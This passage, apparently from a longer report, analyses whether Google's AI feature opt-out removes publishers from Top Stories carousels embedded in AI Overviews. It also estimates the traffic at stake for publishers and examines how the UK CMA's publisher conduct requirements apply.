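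Google's rules for counting impressions don't settle this, because they don't cover a Top Stories row embedded in an AI Overview. According to Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?*, an AI Overview takes up one position on the results page, and every link in it gets that position. A carousel also takes up one position, which all its items share. The page has no entry for Top Stories, so a publisher can't tell whether an embedded row shares the AI Overview's position or has its own.

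Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: When AI Performance Reports Count Impressions* includes a reply from John Mueller of Google, who wrote that Google counts an AI impression when an AI Overview or AI Mode shows a link to the site. Taken literally, that includes a headline card inside an AI Overview, but Mueller was answering questions about other details, such as site icons, and may not have had Top Stories in mind. Wilson-Beales (2026) notes in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, a newsletter article for publishers, that Google's help pages don't explain whether the AI report counts Top Stories links.

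### The argument against a loss

Google also says it doesn't use the opt-out to decide whether to include a site in other parts of Search. Top Stories was one of those parts long before AI Overviews existed, and Google chooses articles for it under separate news policies. So one could argue instead that a site that opts out would keep its Top Stories place.

1. The opt-out doesn't affect whether Google includes a site in other parts of Search.
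2. Top Stories is one of those other parts, wherever Google puts it on the page.
3. An excluded site therefore keeps its place in Top Stories, even inside an AI Overview.

Shehata classifies the embedded carousel by where it appears, while the opposite argument is based on where it came from. The phrase "other parts of Search" doesn't settle the question, because it covers only what isn't an AI feature, and the dispute is about whether the embedded carousel is an AI feature.

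On the day of Shehata's report, Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google wrote its rule for whole features and not for the parts inside them. If Top Stories appears inside an AI feature, the rule can therefore be read as either keeping or removing a site that has opted out. Only Google can settle which reading applies, and it hasn't published a decision.

The help page's exception for services such as Merchant Center and Google Ads might support the opposite argument. A shop that opts out might still have its products or adverts shown alongside an AI answer, because a separate choice governs them. If Google treated Top Stories the same way, a newspaper's cards would still appear.

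But the comparison is weak, because shops sign up for Merchant Center and advertisers for Google Ads, whereas Google considers news publishers for Top Stories automatically. So a newspaper usually hasn't made a separate choice that the opt-out could override. Google's list begins with "such as", so it could include other services, but Top Stories isn't an obvious candidate.

Shehata's argument is the stronger of the two, mainly because Google's wording is broad. Google tells site owners that links to an excluded site won't appear in its AI features, and a Top Stories card is a link. An editor who opted out and then saw the paper's headline inside an AI Overview would reasonably conclude that the setting had failed. Google also announced the carousel about a month before the opt-out, so it could have written an exception.

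The main reason for doubt is that a headline card doesn't need the AI model to use the article. Google could stop grounding its answers in a newspaper's reporting and still show the headline, which might suit many newsrooms. But the current setting's "exclude" option removes links as well as ending grounding. If Shehata is right, sites that opt out could lose placements that, in Search Engine Journal's words, "were never advertised as AI features".

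### Why eligibility for the standalone carousel may not be enough

Shehata expects a site that opts out to stay eligible for standalone carousels, and Google's promise about other parts of Search supports that view. But eligibility only means that Google may choose the site's articles. Google doesn't promise to show a standalone carousel, even for a news search.

Suppose people make 100 different searches about a film festival, and Google shows Top Stories on every results page. On 35 pages the carousel is inside an AI Overview, and on 65 it stands alone. Before opting out, a newspaper covering the festival could appear in the carousel on any of the 100 pages. If Shehata is right and Google leaves the layouts as they are, the newspaper could appear in it on only 65 after opting out.

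Google would have kept its promise in this example. The newspaper's articles are still eligible for every standalone carousel and compete for places there as before. The newspaper loses the other 35 pages because they have no second row where its articles could appear.

The value of standalone eligibility therefore depends on how often Google uses the embedded form. If Google used it on 70 of those pages instead of 35, the newspaper could appear on only the other 30, even with the same eligibility and ranking.

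### What the page could look like without the site

Shehata sees several possibilities for a search that would otherwise have shown the site in an embedded carousel.

The embedded carousel could stay, but without the excluded site. Google would presumably give that site's card to another outlet, so a competitor would gain a headline near the top of the page.

Google could instead move Top Stories back out of the AI Overview. The excluded site could then appear in the standalone carousel, but that carousel would probably be lower on the page, which would also move every other outlet in it down.

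Google could also remove Top Stories from that page, or show two carousels, an embedded one without the site and a standalone one with it. NewzDash didn't find the two-carousel layout in July, but few sites could opt out then, so its data don't rule out Google introducing it for excluded sites.

Based on the help page, the first of these outcomes, an embedded carousel without the site, is the most likely. Under the page's rules, an AI Overview still appears with its remaining sources after one site opts out, and nothing on the page suggests that Google would rearrange the results to give that site another place.

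The page layout is a practical reason to expect the same. All the outlets on a results page share one layout, so Google can't show an embedded carousel for The Guardian and a standalone one for an excluded competitor without showing both rows. If one exclusion were enough to move the carousel, a single small site could push every other outlet's headlines down the page, which Google is unlikely to want.

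This could change if many large outlets opted out. Google can replace one missing source in an embedded carousel, but if most of the main outlets covering a story were missing, the carousel might no longer be useful to readers. Google would then have a reason to restore the standalone carousel for that search. A test that excluded one newspaper wouldn't show how Google would respond if fifty opted out.

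The similar carousels in AI Mode are different because AI Mode has no obvious place to show a standalone carousel instead. A site that opts out would probably not appear in those carousels, but it would be losing a new placement, not one that Top Stories used to provide.

### How many appearances are at stake

NewzDash's rates allow a rough estimate of the loss. A site that appears in Top Stories on 1,000 American results pages would have about 155 of those appearances in embedded carousels and 845 in standalone ones if it matched the NewzDash average of 15.5%. A site that covers only entertainment would have about 350 embedded appearances, based on the 35.05% rate for that topic. The table shows how many of the 1,000 appearances each site would lose by opting out.

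| What Google does on the pages with embedded carousels | Average site | Entertainment site |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the embedded carousel without the site | 155 lost | 350 lost |
| Restores a standalone carousel that includes the site | None lost, but 155 probably move down the page | None lost, but 350 probably move down the page |
| Restores it on 40% of those pages and keeps the embedded carousel on the rest | 93 lost | 210 lost |
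| Removes Top Stories from the page | 155 lost, and other outlets lose theirs too | 350 lost, and other outlets lose theirs too |
| Leaves the site in the embedded carousel | None lost | None lost |

The 40% is an invented figure for a mixed response. The last row shows what would happen if Shehata's inference were wrong. With the most likely layout, judging by the help page, the average site would lose about 15% of its Top Stories appearances and the entertainment site about 35%. A health site would lose only about 15 appearances in 1,000, because Google rarely embedded the carousel on health searches.

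These estimates assume that Google is equally likely to choose a site for either form of the carousel, which may not be true. Shehata advises publishers to check whether the mix of outlets differs between the two. If an average site were half as likely to get a card in an embedded carousel as in a standalone one, about 84 of its 1,000 appearances would be embedded. If it were twice as likely, about 268 would be. A newsroom's own count would therefore be much more useful than the NewzDash average.

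The estimates also assume that July's rates still apply and that the site's appearances are spread across searches roughly as they are in NewzDash's sample. Both assumptions are doubtful because Google was still rolling out the carousel in July and has expanded it since.

An appearance here means a results page where the site has a card anywhere in the row. This differs from an impression in Search Console, where Google typically counts a card in a carousel only after it scrolls into view. A site that is usually eighth in the row could have 155 embedded appearances and far fewer impressions, and it would lose less by opting out than a site that is usually first.

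### Google's silence since July

Google has had several chances to settle the question, including when it released the opt-out worldwide, when it updated the help page in October, as Schwartz reported, and when it added click data on 1 December. Wilson-Beales wrote that day that Google still hadn't confirmed that a site that opts out loses its Top Stories place.

Google's silence is weak evidence at best. It slightly supports Shehata's view, because Google could reassure publishers with one sentence if excluded sites kept their embedded places. But companies leave gaps in their help pages for many reasons, and Google may not have thought this case important enough to address.

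NewzDash promised to test whether publishers that opt out disappear from the embedded carousel but stay eligible for the standalone one. It doesn't appear to have published a result by 1 December. Shepard's experiment is the closest substitute, but it only shows that the opt-out removes ordinary links from AI answers.

### A test that would settle it

A publisher can start without opting out, by finding an article in an embedded carousel, saving a screenshot and checking that the AI Overview doesn't link to the article anywhere else. It can then look up the article's impressions in the AI report for the same date. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* explains that the report groups data by page and uses Pacific Time, so a British newsroom has to allow for the time difference.

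If several such articles have no AI impressions after Google has finished processing the data, Google apparently doesn't count embedded cards as links in an AI feature, which would weaken Shehata's argument. If they do have AI impressions, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have appeared in AI Mode or in an AI Overview for another search. But if Google does count the cards, its rule that excluded sites get no impressions from AI features implies that a site that opts out would lose its Top Stories place.

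A site can find out how opting out affects its place in Top Stories only by doing it. Search Engine Journal suggests excluding one section of the site from the AI features and watching that section's eligibility for Top Stories. A newsroom can't observe eligibility directly, so it would have to record where its articles appear.

A newspaper with separate addresses for its film and television coverage could run the test like this.

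1. Register each section as its own property in Search Console, and check that both regularly appear in embedded carousels.
2. Choose searches that stay in the news for weeks, such as the names of actors, long-running programmes and film studios. Run the same list at the same times each day for two weeks, from phones in the same country with no Preferred Sources selected.
3. Save a screenshot of every results page after scrolling through the whole carousel. Record whether the carousel is embedded or standalone, which outlets are in it and the full address of each article from the newspaper.
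4. Exclude the film section and leave the television section unchanged. Wait a few days for Google to process the change, then repeat the searches for two weeks.
5. Include the film section again, and repeat the searches once more to see whether its cards return.

The television section guards against a false result, because both sections would lose cards if embedded carousels were cut for entertainment searches in general. Opting the film section back in is a second check, because a coincidental drop is unlikely to reverse on the day the newspaper changes the setting back. This step may not take long, since Shepard's site disappeared from AI answers within an hour of opting out and returned almost as fast after opting back in.

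The full address of each article matters because the newspaper could keep its place in the carousel with a different article. For example, Google might replace an excluded film review with an interview from the television section, and a log that recorded only the newspaper's name would show no change.

It wouldn't take many searches to find out whether the cards disappear. Suppose film articles normally appear in 30% of the embedded carousels for the chosen searches. If the opt-out had no effect, the chance of finding none in 20 carousels would be 0.7 to the 20th power, or less than 1 in 1,000. The real chance would be higher because repeated searches on one story often produce the same carousel, but a few dozen carousels on different stories should be enough.

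Finding out how Google changes the layout would take longer. Suppose 35% of the carousels are embedded before the test, and Google restores the standalone form whenever an excluded film article would have been in the row. If film articles appear in 30% of carousels, the embedded share would fall from 35% to about 24.5%. The newspaper would need around 300 results pages with Top Stories in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, and more if many of the pages covered the same story.

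The log could then support one of these conclusions, provided the television section stayed steady.

| Film cards in embedded carousels | Standalone carousels | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Disappear | No more common than before | Shehata is right, and the site loses the appearances |
| Disappear | More common, with film cards in them | Shehata is right about the embedded place, but the site keeps many appearances |
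| Stay | No more common than before | Shehata is wrong |
| Disappear | As common as before, but with fewer film cards | The opt-out may be affecting other parts of Search, contrary to Google's promise |

The newspaper couldn't build this table from Search Console alone. Schwartz reports that Google withholds individual AI queries for privacy reasons, so the newspaper couldn't match Search Console's AI figures to the searches on its list. The AI report also doesn't separate Top Stories links from the other links in an AI Overview. If the film section's AI impressions fell to zero, the newspaper would know that the opt-out had worked, but not whether its cards had moved to a standalone carousel.

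Total traffic would be an even poorer guide. *Google AI Impressions Moved With No Clear Traffic Change In 10 Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes one company's page tests, in which most changes that raised or lowered AI impressions produced no clear change in organic traffic. A newspaper that tracked only its visitor numbers could therefore fail to notice that it had lost its embedded cards.

Outsiders could also track the headlines of a publisher that has publicly said it opted out. If they still appeared in embedded carousels more than a week after the change, that would be strong evidence against Shehata's claim, as long as the publisher confirmed that the setting covered those articles. Their absence would mean much less unless they had often appeared there before.

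## How much traffic is at stake?

No one appears to have published how much traffic a news site loses by opting out. The best experiment on AI Overviews found that they cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appear. A site that opts out wouldn't recover most of those clicks, because the Overviews stay on the page. It can better estimate its potential loss from the number of clicks it gets from Google's AI features, which Google began to show in Search Console on 1 December. For newsrooms that depend on Discover, the AI features there may matter more than the embedded carousel.

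### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Sen of Carnegie Mellon University describe an experiment in which they randomly assigned 1,065 people in the United States to groups. The participants installed a Chrome extension that recorded the results pages Google showed them and the links they clicked, for two weeks each in January and February 2026.

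- 396 people used Google as usual.
- For 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- For 295 people, it replaced the usual results page with AI Mode.

Random assignment matters because Google doesn't choose searches for AI Overviews at random. In the ordinary browsing records analysed in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of that gap could come from differences between the searches. Someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce may not click anything, with or without an Overview. Agarwal and Sen hid Overviews from some people at random, so they could compare the same kinds of search with and without them.

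They revised their figures slightly between April and June. In the June version, as PPC Land reports it, the people who used Google as usual and those whose Overviews the extension removed made 68,089 searches between them. About 41% of the searches triggered an AI Overview. On those searches, people who saw the Overview clicked 0.37 unpaid links to outside websites per search, and people who didn't see it clicked 0.62. (The April draft has 70,132 searches, 42%, and 0.38 and 0.61 clicks.)

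Every 100 searches with an AI Overview sent websites about 37 visits, and would have sent about 62 without it. Agarwal and Sen calculate the drop as 39.8%. With the Overview, 73% of searches ended without a click to an outside site, compared with 54% without it. The two groups clicked at about the same rate on searches that didn't trigger an Overview, where the extension changed nothing.

The 40% fall applies only to searches with an AI Overview. Across all searches in the April draft, people who used Google as usual made 0.52 outside clicks per search, about 19% fewer than the 0.64 made by people who never saw an Overview. The loss on news searches may have been much smaller at the time, because NewzDash found AI Overviews on only 5.38% of searches for breaking news and major headlines in March. If readers of breaking news behaved like the participants, Overviews would have reduced outside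 clicks from those searches by only about 2%.

Nearly all the loss came from AI Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. With an Overview there, the first ordinary link got 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 without it. Removing an Overview from lower on the page made no measurable difference. Google may put Overviews lower for certain kinds of search, so position may not explain the whole difference. But the result is consistent with the concern that a long AI-written answer takes readers from a standalone Top Stories carousel below it.

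The experiment didn't measure the effect of an embedded carousel, because it ended in February, four months before the new layout appeared. It also covered desktop computers, while Google's American launch was on phones. In the podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal told Seufert that Google was adding carousels of links to AI Overviews and that their effect wasn't yet known.

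The AI Mode group clicked the least, about 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for people who used Google as usual. Many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or found a way around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

### Google's account of stable traffic

In an August 2025 blog post, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Google described the total number of unpaid clicks from Search to websites as "relatively stable" year over year. It also said it was sending slightly more "quality clicks", visits where the user doesn't quickly return to the results.

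Total clicks can stay the same even when clicks per search fall sharply. For example, people might make 100 searches and click 60 outside links one year, then make 120 searches and click 60 outside links the next. Clicks per search would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.5, and at the old rate websites would have received 72 clicks in the second year. Google compares one year with another, while Agarwal and Sen compare Search with and without AI Overviews.

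Google says that AI features lead people to search more, which could make up for some of the loss. Agarwal and Sen found no clear difference in the number of searches, but their experiment was too small to rule one out. In the April draft, people who saw Overviews averaged 98 searches over the two weeks, and people who didn't see them made about 5 fewer, with a margin of error of about 17 either way.

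Counting each person's total clicks avoids this problem because the total includes the effect of any extra searching. On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw the Overviews made about 16 clicks each to outside sites over the two weeks, while people who didn't see them made 23 to 24. Two weeks is still too short to show whether AI features gradually lead people to use Google for more things.

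The June version of the experiment found no meaningful difference in the quality of visits between people who saw AI Overviews and people who didn't, according to PPC Land. It measured how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. This conflicts with a claim by Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, that AI Overviews remove "bounce clicks" rather than useful traffic, as reported by Search Engine Journal. If she were right, the extra visits from people who didn't see Overviews should have been worse on average.

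Google could have something else in mind. Sen told Seufert that the experiment couldn't track whether people went on to buy anything, and that it recorded too few clicks on links inside AI Overviews to study closely. For a newspaper that earns money from advertising, though, time on the page and quick exits are reasonable measures of a visit's value.

### Why opting out wouldn't bring those clicks back

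The extension removed the whole AI Overview, whereas the opt-out removes only one site from it. If the remaining sites still provide a full answer, the reader has no more reason to click than before.

Based on the June figures, a newspaper that gets a tenth of the outside clicks from 1,000 searches that trigger an AI Overview would receive 37 clicks if Google showed the Overviews and 62 if it didn't. If the newspaper opts out, it loses any of the 37 clicks that come from links inside the Overviews, though it may get some of those readers back through ordinary results. Opting out doesn't raise its total to the 62 clicks it would get if Google showed no Overviews.

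In an article for ProMarket, a site about competition policy, Agarwal and Sen estimate that links inside AI Overviews get about 8% of all clicks. If that means 8% of clicks on searches with an Overview, the newspaper would give up about 3 of its 37 clicks. If it means 8% of clicks on all searches, the links must have received more than a quarter of the clicks on searches with an Overview, and the newspaper would give up about 10. Either way, it would not recover most of the 25 clicks it lost to Overviews.

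Agarwal and Sen argue that a publisher is "unlikely to receive any traffic" when an AI Overview is present, whether or not the publisher opts out. That is an exaggeration, since their own participants clicked 37 outside links for every 100 searches with an Overview. But they are right that opting out may not restore lost traffic.

### One site's estimate of 21%

A site that opts out can estimate how many clicks the AI features were sending it by measuring how far its clicks drop. On 9 November, Southern (2026) reported a test of this kind in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*. The test also showed a possible increase in clicks on the site's regular listings. Search Console didn't yet report AI clicks, so opting out was one of the few ways to estimate them.

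The lift matters because a site that opts out would then lose less than 21% of its clicks. If a site gets 1,000 clicks a week, 210 of them from AI features, and the other 790 rise by a hypothetical 5% after it opts out, it would end up with about 830 clicks, a net loss of 17%. A rise in those other clicks could also come from a busy week or a change in ranking.

The 21% is hard to apply to a newspaper. The share depends on how often Google shows AI Overviews for a site's subjects, how often those Overviews link to the site, and whether readers want more than the Overviews give them. An estimate from one site can't show how much these factors vary between sites. It also combines AI Overviews with AI Mode, so it doesn't show how many clicks come from an embedded Top Stories carousel.

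The 8% from the browser experiment therefore seems unlikely to hold for every site. The two figures count different things, but a site that relied on the 8% alone could badly underestimate how much traffic it gets from AI features.

### What Search Console now shows

Publishers no longer have to opt out to estimate how much traffic is at stake. On 1 December, Loew announced on Google's blog that sites worldwide would begin to see clicks and click-through rates from AI features (*Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates*, 2026). A month earlier, with a UK compliance date approaching, Google had nothing to announce about more AI data, according to Southern (*Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*, 2026).

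Search Console has one report for AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search, and another for the AI features in Discover. Both now include clicks. They had no click data when Google introduced them and the opt-out in June, although the search consultant Natalie Arney wrote at the time that they showed what a site would lose by opting out, as Search Engine Journal recounted.

Google's post also says that AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week". Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, had made the same claim in July. Southern (2026) pointed out at the time, in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*, that outsiders couldn't check it. But AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, so two billion clicks a week would be less than one per user.

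The new reports show each site only its own part of that total. They are also inconvenient for large newsrooms because staff have to export the AI figures by hand. Wilson-Beales notes that these figures aren't in the Search Console API, which other software uses to collect data.

### Half of sites, but perhaps far fewer than half of clicks

In the same post, Google claimed more specifically that 50% of sites with daily impressions in its AI features in Search have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Google counts each site equally, whether its links appear a hundred times a day or a million. The table uses four invented sites to show how misleading that could be.

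| Site | AI impressions | AI clicks | AI click-through rate | Rate in Search overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 3% |
| B | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 2% |
| C | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 2% |
| D | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 3% |

Half of these hypothetical sites have a higher click-through rate in AI features than in Search overall, as Google says is true of real sites. But the four sites together get 1,570 clicks from 202,000 AI impressions, a rate of about 0.8%, which is lower than each site's rate in Search overall.

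Early checks of real sites show a similar spread. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, looked at about ten sites with a total of 165 million AI impressions and roughly 250,000 clicks. Their combined click-through rate was 0.15%, but individual sites' rates ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. One site had 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks. Without it, the combined rate would have been about 0.7%.

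Schwartz's blog had a click-through rate of 0.7% in AI features and 0.4% in Search overall. Other sites he checked had much lower rates in AI features. He also polled people who work in search, and slightly more of them reported a higher rate in Search overall than in AI features. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) describes a ten-site check in which the combined rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate for web search. None of this contradicts Google, because a rate combined across sites depends mostly on the largest ones.

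Wilson-Beales found that Google's claim wasn't true of most of the sites he checked. Between the two periods he compared, every site's AI impressions in Search rose, but most sites' click-through rates fell. He says his sites aren't a fair sample of the web, and he doesn't accuse Google of being wrong. On the typical site, AI features brought a "noticeable minority" of clicks from web search. That is vaguer than the 21% figure, but it's more relevant to newsrooms because several of the sites belonged to publishers.

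Wilson-Beales also compared new and old articles on two sites. New articles had a higher click-through rate both in AI features and in Search overall, so the difference in AI features may be due more to readers' interest in new stories than to the features themselves.

A site with a higher click-through rate in AI features than in Search overall hasn't necessarily gained readers from those features. The overall rate includes searches where the site ranks eighth or ninth and hardly anyone clicks, while its AI links may appear mostly in searches where it already ranks near the top and would have received many clicks anyway. To measure any gain, Google would have to compare the same searches with and without the AI features, as Agarwal and Sen did.

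### Whether the AI clicks include Top Stories

Google hasn't said whether the AI report counts embedded Top Stories links. Wilson-Beales calls this the biggest gap in the report, because a headline card is a very different placement from a source link beside an AI-written sentence. If Google counts both, he writes, some healthy click-through rates could reflect clicks on Top Stories links.

For example, a newspaper's source links might appear 10,000 times in AI Overviews and get 100 clicks, a rate of 1%. Its headline cards might appear 2,000 times in embedded carousels and get 160 clicks (8%). If Google counts them together, the newspaper sees 260 clicks from 12,000 impressions (2.2%). An editor might conclude that readers often click through from AI answers, when most of the clicks came from the carousels.

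The gap also affects the estimate of how much traffic the newspaper would lose by opting out. If the report includes the 160 card clicks, the newspaper can see all the clicks it would give up, but not how many come from Top Stories. If the report leaves them out, it shows only 100 clicks at risk, and the true figure would be 260 if Shehata is right that the opt-out removes the cards. That combination isn't the most likely, because the cards' absence from the report would be evidence against Shehata's view.

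Wilson-Beales suggests picking ten stories with strong AI click-through rates and searching for their main topics while those topics are still in the news. If a newsroom never finds its headlines in an embedded carousel, it has little reason to worry about how Google counts them.

A newsroom that finds them still can't count the clicks directly. The earlier estimate was that an average site would lose about 15% of its Top Stories appearances, but the share of clicks lost could be larger because cards near the top of the page may attract more clicks. If they were twice as likely to be clicked as cards in a standalone carousel, that 15% of appearances would supply about 26% of Top Stories clicks.

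### Clicks exposed and clicks lost

Wilson-Beales advises publishers to add up their AI clicks from Search and Discover before they opt out. He describes the total as the traffic exposed, and warns that it isn't the traffic a site would lose. Some people who would have clicked a link in an AI Overview will find the same site among the ordinary results.

The AI click count also excludes readers a site might win back by opting out, because they don't click now. Suppose an AI Overview states the verdict of a newspaper's restaurant review, and most people don't click through to the review. If the newspaper opts out and the Overview becomes vaguer, some of them may do so.

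The net loss is the number of AI clicks a site gives up, minus the readers who still reach it through other links and those who now click because the Overview no longer answers their question. For example, a site that gives up 12,000 AI clicks a month, keeps 3,000 of those readers through ordinary results and gains 1,000 others would lose 8,000 clicks a month. It would gain traffic only if the two groups together outnumbered the 12,000, which seems unlikely while Google can write a similar answer from other sites.

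A site may recover fewer of its lost clicks when they came from headline cards than when they came from source links. Someone who wants to read about a resignation and sees cards from three outlets will probably choose one of them rather than look for a fourth lower on the page. A newspaper that drops out of the carousel would then lose most of those readers to competitors. But someone who clicks a source link may want that particular article, and could find it again in the ordinary results. No published figures separate the two kinds of click, so this is only a reason to be careful about applying a recovery rate from one kind of site to another.

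### Discover

Many newsrooms could have the most traffic at stake in Discover, which supplied about two thirds of publishers' Google traffic in NewzDash's analysis. Google applies the opt-out only to Discover's AI features, not to the whole feed. *Google Launches Dedicated Generative AI Search Performance Reports in Search Console*, an article by the marketing agency TechWyse, says that excluded sites continue to appear in the regular feed.

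On most of the publisher sites Wilson-Beales checked, AI features made up a large part of the site's visibility in Discover but a much smaller part of its clicks. One site got almost no AI traffic there. The figures could mean that readers get enough from the AI summary to move on, or that Google chooses stories for AI features that wouldn't have earned many clicks anyway.

With a low click-through rate, a site that opts out gives up many impressions but few visits. The effect on traffic also depends on what Google shows instead. If an ordinary card for the same article replaces the AI summary, the site could gain clicks. If Google keeps the summary and drops the site's link, the site loses those visits. As with Top Stories, staying eligible for the ordinary feed doesn't guarantee that Google will show the article there.

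According to Wilson-Beales, Google doesn't explain whether a site's main Discover totals already include AI clicks and impressions, so he advises against adding the two sets of figures or subtracting one from the other. It is safer to compare an article's AI click-through rate with its overall Discover rate for the same dates.

This example uses an invented newspaper with a million Google clicks a month and assumes that the main totals include AI clicks. Discover supplies 670,000 of the clicks, including 70,000 from AI features. Web search supplies the other 330,000, of which 40,000 appear in the AI report for Search. Top Stories supplies 100,000 of the web search clicks, including 15,000 from embedded carousels. The table shows how many clicks the newspaper would lose each month if opting out removes its embedded cards and brings no clicks from readers who didn't click before.

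| Share of exposed clicks that return through other links | AI report already includes embedded cards | AI report leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110,000 (11%) | 125,000 (12.5%) |
| A quarter | 82,500 (8.3%) | 93,750 (9.4%) |
| Half | 55,000 (5.5%) | 62,500 (6.3%) |

In this example, the newspaper has more than four times as many clicks at stake in Discover's AI features as in embedded carousels. An entertainment site that gets most of its readers from Top Stories and few from Discover could easily have more at stake in the carousels. Both sites could see their AI clicks in Search Console, but they would have to opt out at least one section to learn how many of those readers come back.

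## Do UK competition rules protect the placement of a site that opts out?

UK rules protect a site's place in standalone Top Stories carousels, but probably don't yet protect its place in those embedded in AI Overviews. Since 3 December 2026, a CMA conduct requirement has barred Google from penalising sites that opt out, but only in the parts of Search outside its AI features. A separate requirement on fair ranking, which takes effect on 17 December, also covers results inside AI features, so it gives publishers a better argument for protection there. Neither requirement addresses Top Stories carousels inside AI Overviews.

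### How the CMA came to regulate the opt-out

A conduct requirement is a binding rule for a firm with strategic market status, meaning a firm with substantial, entrenched market power and a strategically significant position in a digital activity. The CMA gave Google this status in general search on 10 October 2025. The designation covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover, but not the Gemini assistant.

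On 28 January 2026 the CMA proposed a requirement on publishers' content. According to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026), publishers had no realistic option but to let Google collect their pages. Google Search and Discover supplied 37% of online referrals to a group of news and press publishers, more than all other outside sources combined. The CMA didn't consider nosnippet an effective alternative. It cited research Google published in 2019, in which a similar loss of detail cut publishers' traffic by 45%.

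Google replied that it was already "exploring updates" to let sites opt out of AI features in Search, as Tobitt (2026), in *Google ‘exploring updates’ to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews*, reported. The CMA held roundtables in February and imposed the requirement on 3 June. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of that date, Google has these duties:

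- It must give publishers effective controls to withhold their content from the training and grounding of its AI features in Search and its AI services elsewhere. For grounding in Search, a publisher must be able to withhold a directory or a single page.
- It must explain how it uses publishers' content and what the controls do.
- It must give publishers clear and detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI features in Search.
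- It must take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately in those features, and give readers a clear way to reach it.
- It must not penalise publishers for using the controls.

Most of these duties took effect on 3 December. Google has until 3 March 2027 to offer the control for single pages. The requirement lasts until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* say that the engagement figures should include impressions, clicks and click-through rates, separate from the rest of Search, and that publishers should be able to identify visits from AI features. Google added click data to Search Console two days before the deadline. The notes also say that Google should keep the content of sites that block Google-Extended out of the models behind its AI features in Search, but doesn't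 have to remove content it has already added to them.

### Which readers the rules cover

The duties on controls, explanations, figures and attribution apply only to AI responses shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. If readers in Leeds and Chicago search for the same court case, the duties cover only the AI Overview shown in Leeds, whether it uses a British or an American newspaper's report.

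The day after the CMA imposed the requirement, Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, reported that Google would release the controls globally, not only in the UK. None of the opt-out's three choices is limited to British results, so a London newspaper that chooses "exclude" presumably loses its links in Google's AI search features abroad too.

The rule against penalties in paragraph 9 of the notice isn't limited to the UK. The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), explains that publishers might fear retaliation elsewhere for opting out in the UK. If Google ranked the London newspaper lower in ordinary American results because it had opted out, paragraph 9 could apply.

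An American site that opts out only because of its American readers has a weaker claim. Paragraph 9 protects the use of the controls that the CMA requires, which apply to responses shown in the UK. Google voluntarily offers the same setting for American results.

### Where the protection stops

Under paragraph 9, Google may not downrank publishers that use the controls or "otherwise" disadvantage them compared with publishers that stay in. But the rule applies only to general search "outside of search generative AI features", which the CMA says include AI Overviews.

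Suppose a newspaper that has opted out reviews a new film. If Google shows a standalone carousel below the AI Overview, paragraph 9 forbids Google from leaving out the review because of the opt-out, since that would disadvantage the newspaper outside an AI feature. If the carousel is inside the AI Overview, the rule doesn't seem to apply, because the disadvantage arises within an AI feature.

The newspaper could lose just as many readers in either case. The two cases differ in where Google put the carousel, and paragraph 9 doesn't directly restrict that choice. It requires equal treatment outside AI features, but doesn't require Google to keep any particular feature there.

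A publisher could reply that the embedded carousel isn't an AI feature. The CMA defines AI features as "generative AI-dependent", and Top Stories worked for years without generative AI. The CMA also expects Google to define the scope of its controls by whether a service produces "a substantial amount of generative output". It would be odd if the "Burnham social care" articles lost protection because of the single AI-written sentence above them.

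This argument has some force for very short Overviews but is hard to extend to all of them. The CMA names AI Overviews in its definition without setting a minimum length, and most readers would probably see a carousel inside an Overview as part of the Overview. Google also announced the carousel as part of its AI responses.

The CMA doesn't appear to require Google to remove an excluded site's headline cards, though. The controls must cover training and grounding. In its consultation, the CMA described grounding as including the display of an AI answer's sources, but a headline card can appear without being one of those sources. Google could probably stop using an article to write the AI Overview, keep the card and still comply. If excluded sites do lose their cards, it is because of how Google designed its "exclude" option, not because the regulator required it.

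### The purpose of the requirement

The best argument for reading paragraph 9 more widely is its legal purpose. The CMA can impose only certain types of conduct requirement, and it based the controls and the rule against penalties on its power to stop Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use Google's AI services alongside traditional search.

An embedded carousel could create such an incentive. Before June, a newspaper could appear in Top Stories without being connected to AI Overviews. If it now has to stay in Google's AI features to keep some of those appearances, Google has given it more to lose by opting out, because Google moved a placement the newspaper already had. Offering a new benefit, such as a better-designed source link, would be different because the newspaper could decline it and be no worse off than before.

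The consultation also supports publishers. In it, the CMA wrote that publishers needed controls that wouldn't affect their position or display in general search in a way that reduced their search traffic. The CMA treats AI Overviews as part of general search, so a lost headline card would fit that description. But the CMA wrote that sentence to explain its proposal and didn't include it in the binding text.

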